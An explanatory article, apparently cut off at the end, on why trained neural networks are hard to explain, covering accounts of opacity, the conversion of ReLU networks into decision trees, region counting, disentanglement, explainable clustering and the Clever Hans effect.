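# Transparency and opacity in neural networks: explaining learned decisions in logic or code

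## What makes a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a computer system that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a large collection of adjustable numbers, and a training process then changes those numbers repeatedly until the outputs are close to the ones the engineers want. Such systems now rank posts, sort medical images, score borrowers and write text. Nobody wrote down the rules by which a trained network decides, so people often call it a black box. They can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why the input led to the output.

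Critics usually propose disclosure as the remedy. If the owner publishes the code or the formula, outsiders can check the decision. Companies have sometimes done this, as the social network X did with its recommendation code. How much this helps depends on what the owner publishes and on what hid the reasons. People tend to confuse three complaints: that the system is secret, that its mathematics is non-linear, and that it learned without human labels. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. The general term for the problem is *opacity*. A system is opaque to a given person if that person cannot know or follow its grounds for a decision. Opacity depends on the person because the engineer who trained a credit model and the applicant it turned down rarely lack the same knowledge.

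### Units, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear step. One common step, the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), passes a positive sum on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For two inputs:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

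Suppose x₁ is a loan applicant's income and x₂ is the applicant's debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.4 and b = −0.3. An income of 4 and debts of 3 give a sum of 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the debts rise to 6, the sum falls to −0.7 and the unit outputs zero, as it would for any larger debts at the same income.

This unit descends from the perceptron of 1958, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that perceptrons can carry out simple logical operations such as AND and OR. A perceptron with two yes-or-no inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes AND, so a network this small can be rewritten as one line of logic.

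Networks get their power from layers. Many units receive the same inputs, their outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and so on until a final layer produces a score, a category or a word. A unit in a middle layer combines values that are already mixtures of inputs such as income and debts, and there may be no name for the result.

Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error between the output and the target, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

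new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

Suppose the applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 3 repaid the loan. The target is then 1, so the output of 0.5 was too low. With the squared difference as the error and a step size of 0.01, one correction moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0.54, w₂ from −0.4 to −0.37 and b from −0.3 to −0.29. The output for that applicant rises to 0.76. If the next applicant defaulted, the next correction will undo part of this one. A real network goes through an enormous number of these corrections, and its final weights are their combined result. Nobody chose the value 0.54, and it has no explanation beyond the examples and the order in which they came.

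In supervised learning, people supply the right answer for each example, such as whether a past borrower repaid. In unsupervised learning, the data have no human labels, and the program finds structure in them, for instance by grouping similar customers. Self-supervised learning is a type of unsupervised learning in which the targets come from the data themselves, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text.

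### Five things called "the algorithm"

A journalist or a judge who asks for "the algorithm" behind a decision may mean any of five things. The first is the training code, which carries out the corrections just described. The second is the running code (engineers say inference code), which computes a finished network's outputs. Both are source code in the ordinary sense, written by engineers. The third is the architecture, the layout of layers and connections, which is fixed before any weights are set. The fourth is the weights themselves, and the fifth is the training data, the examples from which the network learned those weights.

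These differ greatly in size. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the training code, running code and architecture of a small language model into one file of 200 lines of Python. He wrote of what larger systems add, "Everything else is just efficiency." Commercial code is only moderately longer. An AI-written guide, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Architecture and Code Overview*, describes a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It puts the central file of the model's running code at 827 lines, or 38 kilobytes, for a network of 61 layers. In the copy hosted online by Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, the weights fill many files of 13.9 gigabytes, each more than 350,000 times the size of that code file. The smaller model in the same family, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights and learned from more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according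 to vLLM's instructions for running it, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

A set of models from the American research institute Ai2 makes it possible to check whether those few hundred lines of code explain a model's behaviour. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of November 2026, announces five small language models, the largest with 2.7 billion weights, together with their training code, their training data and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers compare early and late checkpoints of the same model to find out when a given ability appears. These checkpoints share an architecture and run on the same code, but differ in their weights. If their behaviour also differs, reading the code cannot account for the difference.

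Few developers release as much as Ai2 did. In AI, "open source" mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. The term originally referred to software released with everything its engineers wrote, which is enough to understand a spreadsheet program, for example. A model's weights are set by training, so releasing them gives readers numbers that no engineer wrote. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

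### Three accounts of opacity

The most widely used account of why such systems are hard to follow comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), which covers systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines, Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is published. The third is a mismatch between machine learning's mathematics, which optimizes over a very large number of dimensions, and the way people reason and attach meanings to things. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for illiteracy, but neither removes the mismatch, which the expert faces too.

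In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) asks what would make a model transparent to a competent person, and finds that people use "transparent" to mean three different things.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. It depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton observes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. A person can easily work through the two-input unit above. The largest Olmicro model needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it writes, so a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would take about 85 years to work through a single token.

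*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has a meaning a person can understand. For example, a branch in a medical decision tree may represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying too heavily even on such interpretations. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

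*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training process. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. In 2016, Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead apply the term to the procedure by which a trained model gets from input to output. This shift can mislead, because a company could fully describe its training procedure to a regulator and call that algorithmic transparency without revealing what the network had learned. Creel notes that the confusion arises because a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns.

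Creel's own scheme concentrates on what skilled people fail to understand, rather than on secrecy or illiteracy. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Creel's main claim is that a person can have any one of these without the others. In a smaller network, an engineer who has the weights and an input image can trace the response of every unit and predict the classification, but may have no idea why the network gets the image right or how much each unit contributed. Run opacity has its own causes. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which no one could discover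 by reading the software.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan applicant, who asks to see the algorithm, and the bank publishes the code it runs. The code is no longer secret, but the weights and the data still are. An applicant who cannot program needs help to read the code. A friend who can program will learn how the network performs its arithmetic, which is part of Creel's structural transparency. The friend may also learn useful details from the ordinary code around the network, such as which fields of the application form go into it and the score below which the bank refuses a loan. But the same code with different weights would have approved the loan, so the friend still cannot say why this applicant was rejected, and the network is no closer to passing any of Lipton's tests.

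The bank then discloses the weights as well. The friend can rerun the refusal, and rerun it with a higher income or a smaller debt. If the network is small, the two of them could even work through it by hand. They would then have simulated the decision, in Lipton's sense, but they might not be able to name anything the middle units stood for. Working through one decision would not give them the whole model either. Creel objects to definitions like Lipton's because a single path from input to output may be easy to follow while the rest of the model is not. The remaining obstacle is Burrell's mismatch, which no other file from the bank would remove.

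Simpler models are easier to explain than neural networks. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which converts one weighted sum into a probability, and Lipton reports that the company cited interpretability as a motive. Each input, such as the debt ratio or the number of late payments, has its own weight, so publishing the weights comes close to publishing the reasons for a score. Publishing them also makes the score easier to game. Lipton mentions borrowers who improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. A lender can cite this risk as a reason for secrecy with any kind of model.

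The training code and training data are relevant to other complaints. The applicant could learn from the code what the bank trained the network to predict, which might be default or profit, and from the data whose past loans the network was trained on. Creel gives an example from the courts, where some scores for the risk of reoffending rely on prior arrests. If the police arrest one racial group more often than another for the same offences, the scores will be skewed too, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal it.

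For this applicant, the most valuable document may be a simple record of the inputs the network received when it made the decision. If the record includes someone else's missed payment by mistake, the applicant can contest the refusal on that ground alone, without anyone having to understand the network.

The bank may publish nothing and instead send the applicant a letter attributing the refusal to late payments. Lipton, writing about the right to explanation that the European Union was then proposing, asked how anyone could prove such an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what the system actually computed. A letter can be plausible and even useful to the applicant, yet unfaithful. One simple check is to remove the late payments from the application and run the network again. If the score does not change, the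 letter is probably unfaithful. The check requires the weights, or at least permission to run the network, so an applicant who has only the published code cannot do it.

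## If a network is already a formula, why does the formula explain so little?

A bank that publishes both its code and its weights has published a complete formula for its credit score. A computer runs a network by working through a finite list of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. A programmer with enough time could write out that list as an ordinary program, so the claim that a non-linear network cannot be written as sequential code is false if taken literally. A function is non-linear if its output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, which means that the effect of one input can depend on another. Ordinary programs often compute such functions, and a single "if" is enough to create one.

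### A network small enough to read

The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that takes two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. Switching on x₁ raises the output if x₂ is off and lowers it if x₂ is on, so no weighted sum can compute XOR. Adding a threshold does not help. XOR is the simplest yes-or-no function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, according to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course. A perceptron that computed XOR would have to output 1 when either input alone is on, so each weight would have to exceed the threshold. It would also have to output 0 when both inputs are off, so the threshold could not be negative. The two weights together would then exceed the threshold too, and the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are on.

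Two ReLU units in a middle layer solve the problem. Ma's *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (2025) traces this solution to the textbook *Deep Learning*:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the inputs that are on. The second responds only when both are on, and subtracting it twice cancels the count of two. The same network in if-then lines is:

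```
s = x1 + x2
if s <= 0:        y = 0
else if s <= 1:   y = s
else:             y = 2 - s
```

This program returns the same output as the network for every pair of numbers, not only for zeros and ones. Given 0.5 and 0.2, for example, both return 0.7. The description "exactly one input is on" appears nowhere in the code. People supply it, and it covers four of the infinitely many inputs that the formula covers.

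### Regions and trees

Each of the last three lines of that program applies to one strip of the plane of possible inputs. Mathematicians call such strips *linear regions*, and every ReLU network has them. A ReLU unit is on when it passes its sum along and off when it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, we can delete the others and multiply out what remains, which leaves a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. For example, when both units of the XOR network are on, s − 2(s − 1) simplifies to 2 − s. All inputs that switch on the same units therefore share one linear formula. Within a loan applicant's region, the bank's network behaves like the simple kind of model that FICO uses, with one weight for each input.

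*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses this fact to turn networks into trees of yes-or-no questions. Each branching point tests whether one unit's sum is above zero. When the tree reaches a unit in the second layer, the earlier answers have determined which first-layer units are on, so the new question is also about a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each leaf holds the linear formula for its region. The XOR tree tests whether s is above 0 and then whether it is above 1. That gives four leaves, but one is impossible because any number above 1 is also above 0. The other three are the lines of the program.

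*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, in which signals only run forwards. It also treats the tree's questions as the basic statements of a propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT. In this sense, a network's decisions can already be written exactly in logic. A rule might read "0.5 × income − 0.4 × debts is above 0.3, AND ...", with one such condition for every unit.

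For a very small network, the conversion can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute the square of a number, using 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves. Many of its questions were redundant, such as asking whether x is below 0.32 when x is already known to be below −1.16, and removing them left five leaves:

| Where x lies | What the network computes |
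|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin could see from the boundaries that the network had not learned that a number and its negative have the same square. It gives 0.88 for −1 and 0.64 for 1, a negative number for 0, and about 33 for −10, where the right answer is 100. A reader of these five lines knows what the network does and where it will fail.

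The tree quickly becomes too large to read, because each extra unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already produces 2⁶⁴ branches, which would take more than 500 years to read at a billion per second. Aytekin's paper extends the equivalence to "any activation function", but this adds almost nothing. A smooth curve has no straight pieces, so the tree needs infinitely many branches for even one unit, and Aytekin concedes that this may not be useful.

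Later work has made the conversion faster. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) build only the branches that at least one training example reaches, and add others if a new input needs them. From trends in smaller networks, they estimate that their program would convert a network of 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, while an earlier program would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The tree's outputs match the network's to machine precision. But each question in the tree still weighs many inputs at once, and Monke and colleagues describe the trees as "possibly too complex to understand". They then summarize the tree by calculating how much each input mattered.

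### A million rules or three lines

It would be a mistake to conclude that a network with a huge tree must be complicated. The *tent map* is a counterexample. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and needs two ReLU units:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The graph of g has two straight pieces. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. When g is applied again to its own output, the graph has four pieces. As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) takes every value from 0 to 1, so the second application draws a complete tent over that half. It draws another, in reverse, over the second half. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give 2ᵏ pieces.

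Twenty rounds make a network of 40 hidden units with 1,048,576 pieces, and an exact list of if-then rules needs one rule for each. The 314,573rd rule would be: if x lies between 0.29999924 and 0.30000019, output 1,048,576x − 314,572. This rule is correct, and a reader could check it by hand. It also reveals nothing about the function as a whole, which takes three lines to write with a loop:

```
repeat 20 times:
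    if x <= 1/2 then x = 2x, else x = 2 - 2x
output x
```

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) gives an equivalent formula without a loop. The formula multiplies x by 524,288, drops the whole-number part, and applies the tent map once to what is left.

The length of a description therefore depends on the language it is written in. With only "if" and "then", we must list every case. With loops, the same function fits in three lines, and with an operation that drops the whole-number part of a number, it fits in one. The claim that a network "needs a million rules" is incomplete unless it specifies what the rules may contain. The network itself is a fairly compact language because each unit can contribute to many branches. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that M units can represent a decision tree with 2ᴹ leaves.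 No language makes every function short, but a poorly chosen one can make a simple function look too complex to explain.

Telgarsky proved that the gap remains even if we accept an approximation. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose outputs run from 0 to 1. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network cannot get below that error even with over a million units. The bound is stronger for decision trees with a fixed answer at each leaf. At k = 3, the deep network has 93 units, and a tree with 134 million nodes still has an average error of at least 1/64.

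The proof works by counting how often a graph crosses the height ½. Placing more units side by side adds crossings, while stacking layers multiplies them, so the deep network, a repeated tent map, crosses ½ far more often than the shallower networks in the comparison can. Those networks must stay on one side of ½ while the tents rise and fall many times, so they are on the wrong side about half the time. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this to an older result that shallow electronic logic circuits also need exponentially more parts to do the work of deep ones.

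However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the theorem establishes the advantage of depth only for some explicit functions. Telgarsky constructed one hard function for each k, and the theorem does not imply that training a network on loans or photographs produces a similar function.

### How many regions trained networks have

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, shows that slight random noise in the weights destroys most of the tent construction's pieces. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and counted the linear pieces along straight lines through the space of possible images. The networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy without ever developing an exponential number of pieces. The count was close to the number of units before training and stayed within a small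 multiple of it throughout.

Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), covers inputs with more than one dimension. A typical network with N units and n inputs has at most about Nⁿ/n! regions, whatever its depth, as long as N is much larger than n. For 96 units and two inputs, this comes to 4,608. The crude upper bound, which assumes that each unit doubles the number of regions, is 2⁹⁶. Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions by training networks to memorize random labels, a task for which more regions should help, but the number rose only slightly.

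This suggests that not every trained network is as jagged as a tent map, but it does not make the list of rules readable, because the number of inputs is in the formula's exponent. By the same formula, a credit model with 96 units and 20 inputs could have about 2 × 10²¹ regions. For a network with more inputs than units, such as a 96-unit network reading MNIST's 784 pixels, the bound in the paper goes back to 2⁹⁶. Hanin and Rolnick observed the low counts on lines and flat slices through the input space, not over the whole space.

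Even counting the regions is difficult. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions of a region in the literature. In one of their examples, a network with six hidden units has three regions under some definitions and seven under another. They proved that under any of the definitions, an exact count is intractable in general even for networks with one hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Someone who has every weight of a network may therefore be unable, in practice, to find out whether the network is just one weighted sum. These are worst-case results, and many actual networks will be easier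 to analyze.

### What an exact formula leaves out

A function can be written down in full without being explained. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap wrote that nobody they knew felt they understood how an image-recognition network told a cat from a dog, although every step was open to inspection. They argue that understanding needs a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Kording and Lillicrap suspect that networks that recognize everyday objects will also be hard to compress in this way, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. They allow that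 someone might one day find an "intermediate language" in which to describe trained networks briefly.

Having few steps helps, but it is not enough. The tent program is three lines long, yet a reader cannot guess its output for a given x without running it, because changing x by one millionth can move the output from near 0 to near 1. The loop does show that the program folds the range in half again and again, and from this a reader can work out why the tents are identical and what a twenty-first round would do. The million rules contain the same information, but a reader cannot see either point in them.

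A reader also needs the parts to have names, which Lipton called decomposability. The XOR network is easy to explain because "how many inputs are on" and "both are on" are ideas we already had. The trees of Monke and colleagues test the same nameless mixtures of inputs as the network's middle units. Giving such a mixture a letter makes the program tidier but no easier to understand.

Finally, people usually want a reason that applies beyond their own case. The refused loan applicant could ask the bank for the linear formula of their own region, which would fully and accurately explain the score, including the value of each extra dollar of income. But the formula stops applying as soon as one unit switches on or off. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, the distance from a typical input to the nearest such boundary was inversely proportional to the number of units, so the formulas of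 larger networks tend to cover smaller regions. A neighbour with slightly higher debts may be in a different region, with different weights. A rule such as "we refuse applicants whose debts exceed half their income" would apply to both of them, and they could compare their cases or dispute the rule, even though it might only approximate the network.

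## Does learning without labels make decisions harder to explain?

Learning without labels does not necessarily make decisions harder to explain. The bank's credit network learned from past loans labelled as repaid or defaulted, yet its middle units have no names. Some methods that use no labels make decisions that take one sentence to explain.

### Simple without labels, opaque with them

One such method is *k-means clustering*, which sorts data into k groups, or clusters. The program starts with k points called centres and assigns each data point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

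Suppose a supermarket groups its customers by visits per month and by spending per visit in tens of dollars, and the program places the centres of two groups at (2, 8) and (8, 2). A customer who comes four times a month and spends $30 each time is at (4, 3). The squared distance to the first centre is 2² + 5² = 29 and to the second 4² + 1² = 17, so this customer belongs to the second group. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020) observe in *ExKMC* that the best explanation of such a decision may be that the point is closer to one centre than to any other, but that this hides the part each feature played. In this example we can still work out each feature's part, because the comparison simplifies to whether the number of visits is greater than the spending in tens of dollars. With fifty features, the comparison would depend on all fifty at once, much like the questions in a network's decision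 tree.

Labels do not guarantee that a network's decisions will be easy to explain. The 2021 paper *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* maps which pixels influenced the decisions of a network trained on labelled photographs. For two pictures classified as "horse", the maps highlight a watermark in one and the rider in the other. The network could learn to recognize watermarks even if every training label were correct, because a label gives the right answer but not the way to reach it.

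Labels do supply names for a program's outputs. The bank knows that its network's output stands for default because the labels recorded defaults. The supermarket's program returns only "group 1" and "group 2", so a manager who calls the second group "top-up shoppers" is guessing. But labels don't name the middle units of a deep network.

### Naming a unit after training

Researchers can sometimes name a feature that a network learned without labels. The best-known case is the "cat neuron" in Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the unlabelled frames from its own internal numbers.

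To look for a cat unit, the team then assembled 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and tested every unit as a cat detector, using the best of 20 thresholds for each. The best unit classified about 75% of the pictures correctly, while always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%. Choosing the best of many units inflates the result a little, but the same search in the network before training reached only 66%, so most of the gain over 64.8% came from learning. The team also computed the input image that would excite the unit most, and it looked like a cat's face. Still, the unit misclassified about a quarter of the pictures, so "cat detector" is only partly accurate.

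The unit for human faces did better, at 81.7%. When the team removed the frames with detectable faces and retrained the network, the best score fell to 72.5%. The network had evidently learned to detect faces from the unlabelled videos, but the team needed labelled pictures to find out which unit detected them.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character). They then fitted a simple classifier to the units' values, using reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. The fitting method pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero, and one unit stood out. With a single threshold, that unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

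Radford and colleagues also ran a test that was never done on the cat unit: they held the sentiment unit at a fixed value while the network wrote new reviews. The positive setting produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and the negative one produced lines such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained a kind sentence, so the control was imperfect. But the experiment shows that the unit affected what the network wrote, which a high classification score alone cannot establish.

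In both cases, people started with a concept and looked for a unit that matched it. They would have missed any unit that tracked something nobody had thought of, however important that unit was.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the names

Researchers call a representation *disentangled* when each meaningful property has its own unit, which can then be named. In pictures of discs, for example, one unit would track size and another brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this separation.

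Suppose a program draws the size and brightness of each disc independently from the same bell curve, measuring both from their averages. Plotted against each other, the two values form a round cloud. Now define two other factors:

u = (size + brightness) / √2

v = (size − brightness) / √2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so u and v are also independent and follow the bell curve. A disc one unit larger and one unit dimmer than average has u = 0 and v ≈ 1.41. A second program could draw u and v at random, convert them back into size and brightness, and produce the same pictures equally often. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which program made them. Yet a network that separates size from brightness mixes up u and v, and vice versa.

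The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, not just to round clouds. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one and the data stay the same. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that even an infinite supply of data would not help. A learner can favour size and brightness over u and v only if it has some labels or built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

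Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have a structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not tell which ones without using the labels.

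Labels for the factors themselves, such as income and debts, would help. Labels showing which borrowers repaid do not determine whether a network stores income and debts separately or as two mixtures of them. Supervised training on loans therefore leaves the network much of the same freedom as training without labels.

### The price of if-then rules

Clustering is one of the few areas where mathematicians have worked out how much worse the results get when the rules must be readable. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) defines such rules as a *threshold tree*. Each question in the tree compares one feature with one number, such as whether a customer makes at most five visits a month, and each of the tree's k leaves is a cluster. Placing a customer in a cluster takes at most k − 1 questions, however many features the data have.

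The tree does not describe the original clusters. It replaces them with clusters that the rules fit exactly, so the explanation is always faithful and the loss shows up in the quality of the grouping. The usual measure of quality is the total distance from the points to the centres of their clusters. *k-medians* adds up the differences in each feature, while k-means squares them first. The supermarket customer at (4, 3) is 5 away from the second centre in the k-medians sense and 7 away from the first. A tree that asks only about five visits a month would put this customer in the first group and, if the centres stayed put, add 2 to the total. The *price of explainability* is the worst case, over all possible data, of this ratio:

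cost of the best threshold tree ÷ cost of the best unrestricted clustering

For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that one question is enough to keep the ratio to at most 2 for k-medians and 4 for k-means. For k clusters, their upper bounds grew in proportion to k for k-medians and k² for k-means. They also found data on which the ratio for every tree with k leaves grows at least as fast as the logarithm of k.

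Their method starts from an ordinary clustering and repeatedly picks the question that separates the fewest points from their centres. Standard programs for building decision trees can do arbitrarily badly at this task. For example, the data might be two groups of 500 points side by side, with one stray point far above each. The best three clusters are the two groups and the pair of strays. A standard program first divides left from right, because that sorts nearly all the points correctly, but this also splits the strays. Three clusters allow only one more question, so at least one stray has to share a cluster with a group, and the error grows without limit as the strays move away.

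In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) nearly closed the gap for k-medians. They analyzed a method that picks its questions at random from those that separate at least two of the remaining centres. On average, the total distance from points to their centres is at most 1 + H(k − 1) times that of the original clustering, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This bound is again 2 for two clusters, about 3.83 for ten, and about 8.48 for a thousand.

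A simple case shows where the sum comes from. Suppose a point is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other k − 1 centres are all at a huge distance D, each in its own direction. A random question separates a centre from the point with probability proportional to that centre's distance, so the first question separates the point from its own centre with probability about 1/((k − 1)D). If that happens, the point ends up about D away from its new centre. Multiplying this distance by the probability gives an expected extra distance of 1/(k − 1). More probably, the question removes one of the distant centres. The next question then has k − 2 left and adds 1/(k − 2), and so on down to 1. Adding the original distance of 1 gives 1 + H(k − 1). It was harder to prove that no arrangement of centres is worse.

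Gupta and colleagues also constructed data on which every threshold tree has nearly ln k times the error of the best clustering when k is large, so no method can improve much on theirs in the worst case. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent has since proved that a program can meet the same bound without random choices, provided the number of clusters or features is fixed. For k-means, the worst-case ratio is much higher, between a constant multiple of k and a constant multiple of k ln ln k, because squaring distances makes a few badly placed points add far more to the error.

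Clustering trees do better on ordinary data than in the worst case. In the experiments of Frost and colleagues, trees with k leaves had 5 to 30% more error than standard k-means. With two to four times as many leaves, the excess fell to 1 or 2% on eleven datasets, but not on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They suspect that single pixels are the wrong features for grouping pictures. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation for the good results. If the groups are well separated and have few outlying points, the tree's error usually stays close to that of the best clustering without a tree, even with many clusters.

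The choice of features matters even more in the results of *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025). Some of the data consisted of ordinary measurements, but for photographs and newsgroup posts, the paper used the internal numbers that a neural network had computed for each item. The table compares k-means with one of the strongest tree methods, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

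| Data | Inputs | k-means and true categories | Tree and true categories | Tree and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 measurements | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Dry beans | 16 measurements | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 512 network values | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Newsgroup posts | 768 network values | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The last two datasets also have more inputs and more categories, so the network values may not be the whole cause. But even a perfect tree would be little help there, since it would consist of questions such as whether value 212 is below 0.03. Argov and Wagner mention trees in which each question weighs several features at once. Such trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but they bring back the unreadable mixtures of features that threshold trees were meant to remove.

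### Right for the wrong reasons

A model trained without labels can also pick up accidental cues, as the horse classifier did. Researchers call this the *Clever Hans effect*, after an early twentieth-century German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was reacting to its handler's posture and expression.

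Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the effect in models that other developers build on in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024 preprint, the source of the figures here; journal version 2025). They trained a small classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the output of PubMedCLIP, a network that turns medical images into lists of numbers. The X-rays came from a large hospital archive without COVID cases and from a mixed collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, giving sick and healthy patients equal weight. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy patients, though this rate is uncertain because it is based on only 25 images, 10 of them misclassified.

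To find the cause, the team used a method called BiLRP. It takes the network's similarity score for two images and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among pairs of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from lettering printed on both images. The method didn't require the diagnoses or any record of where the images came from.

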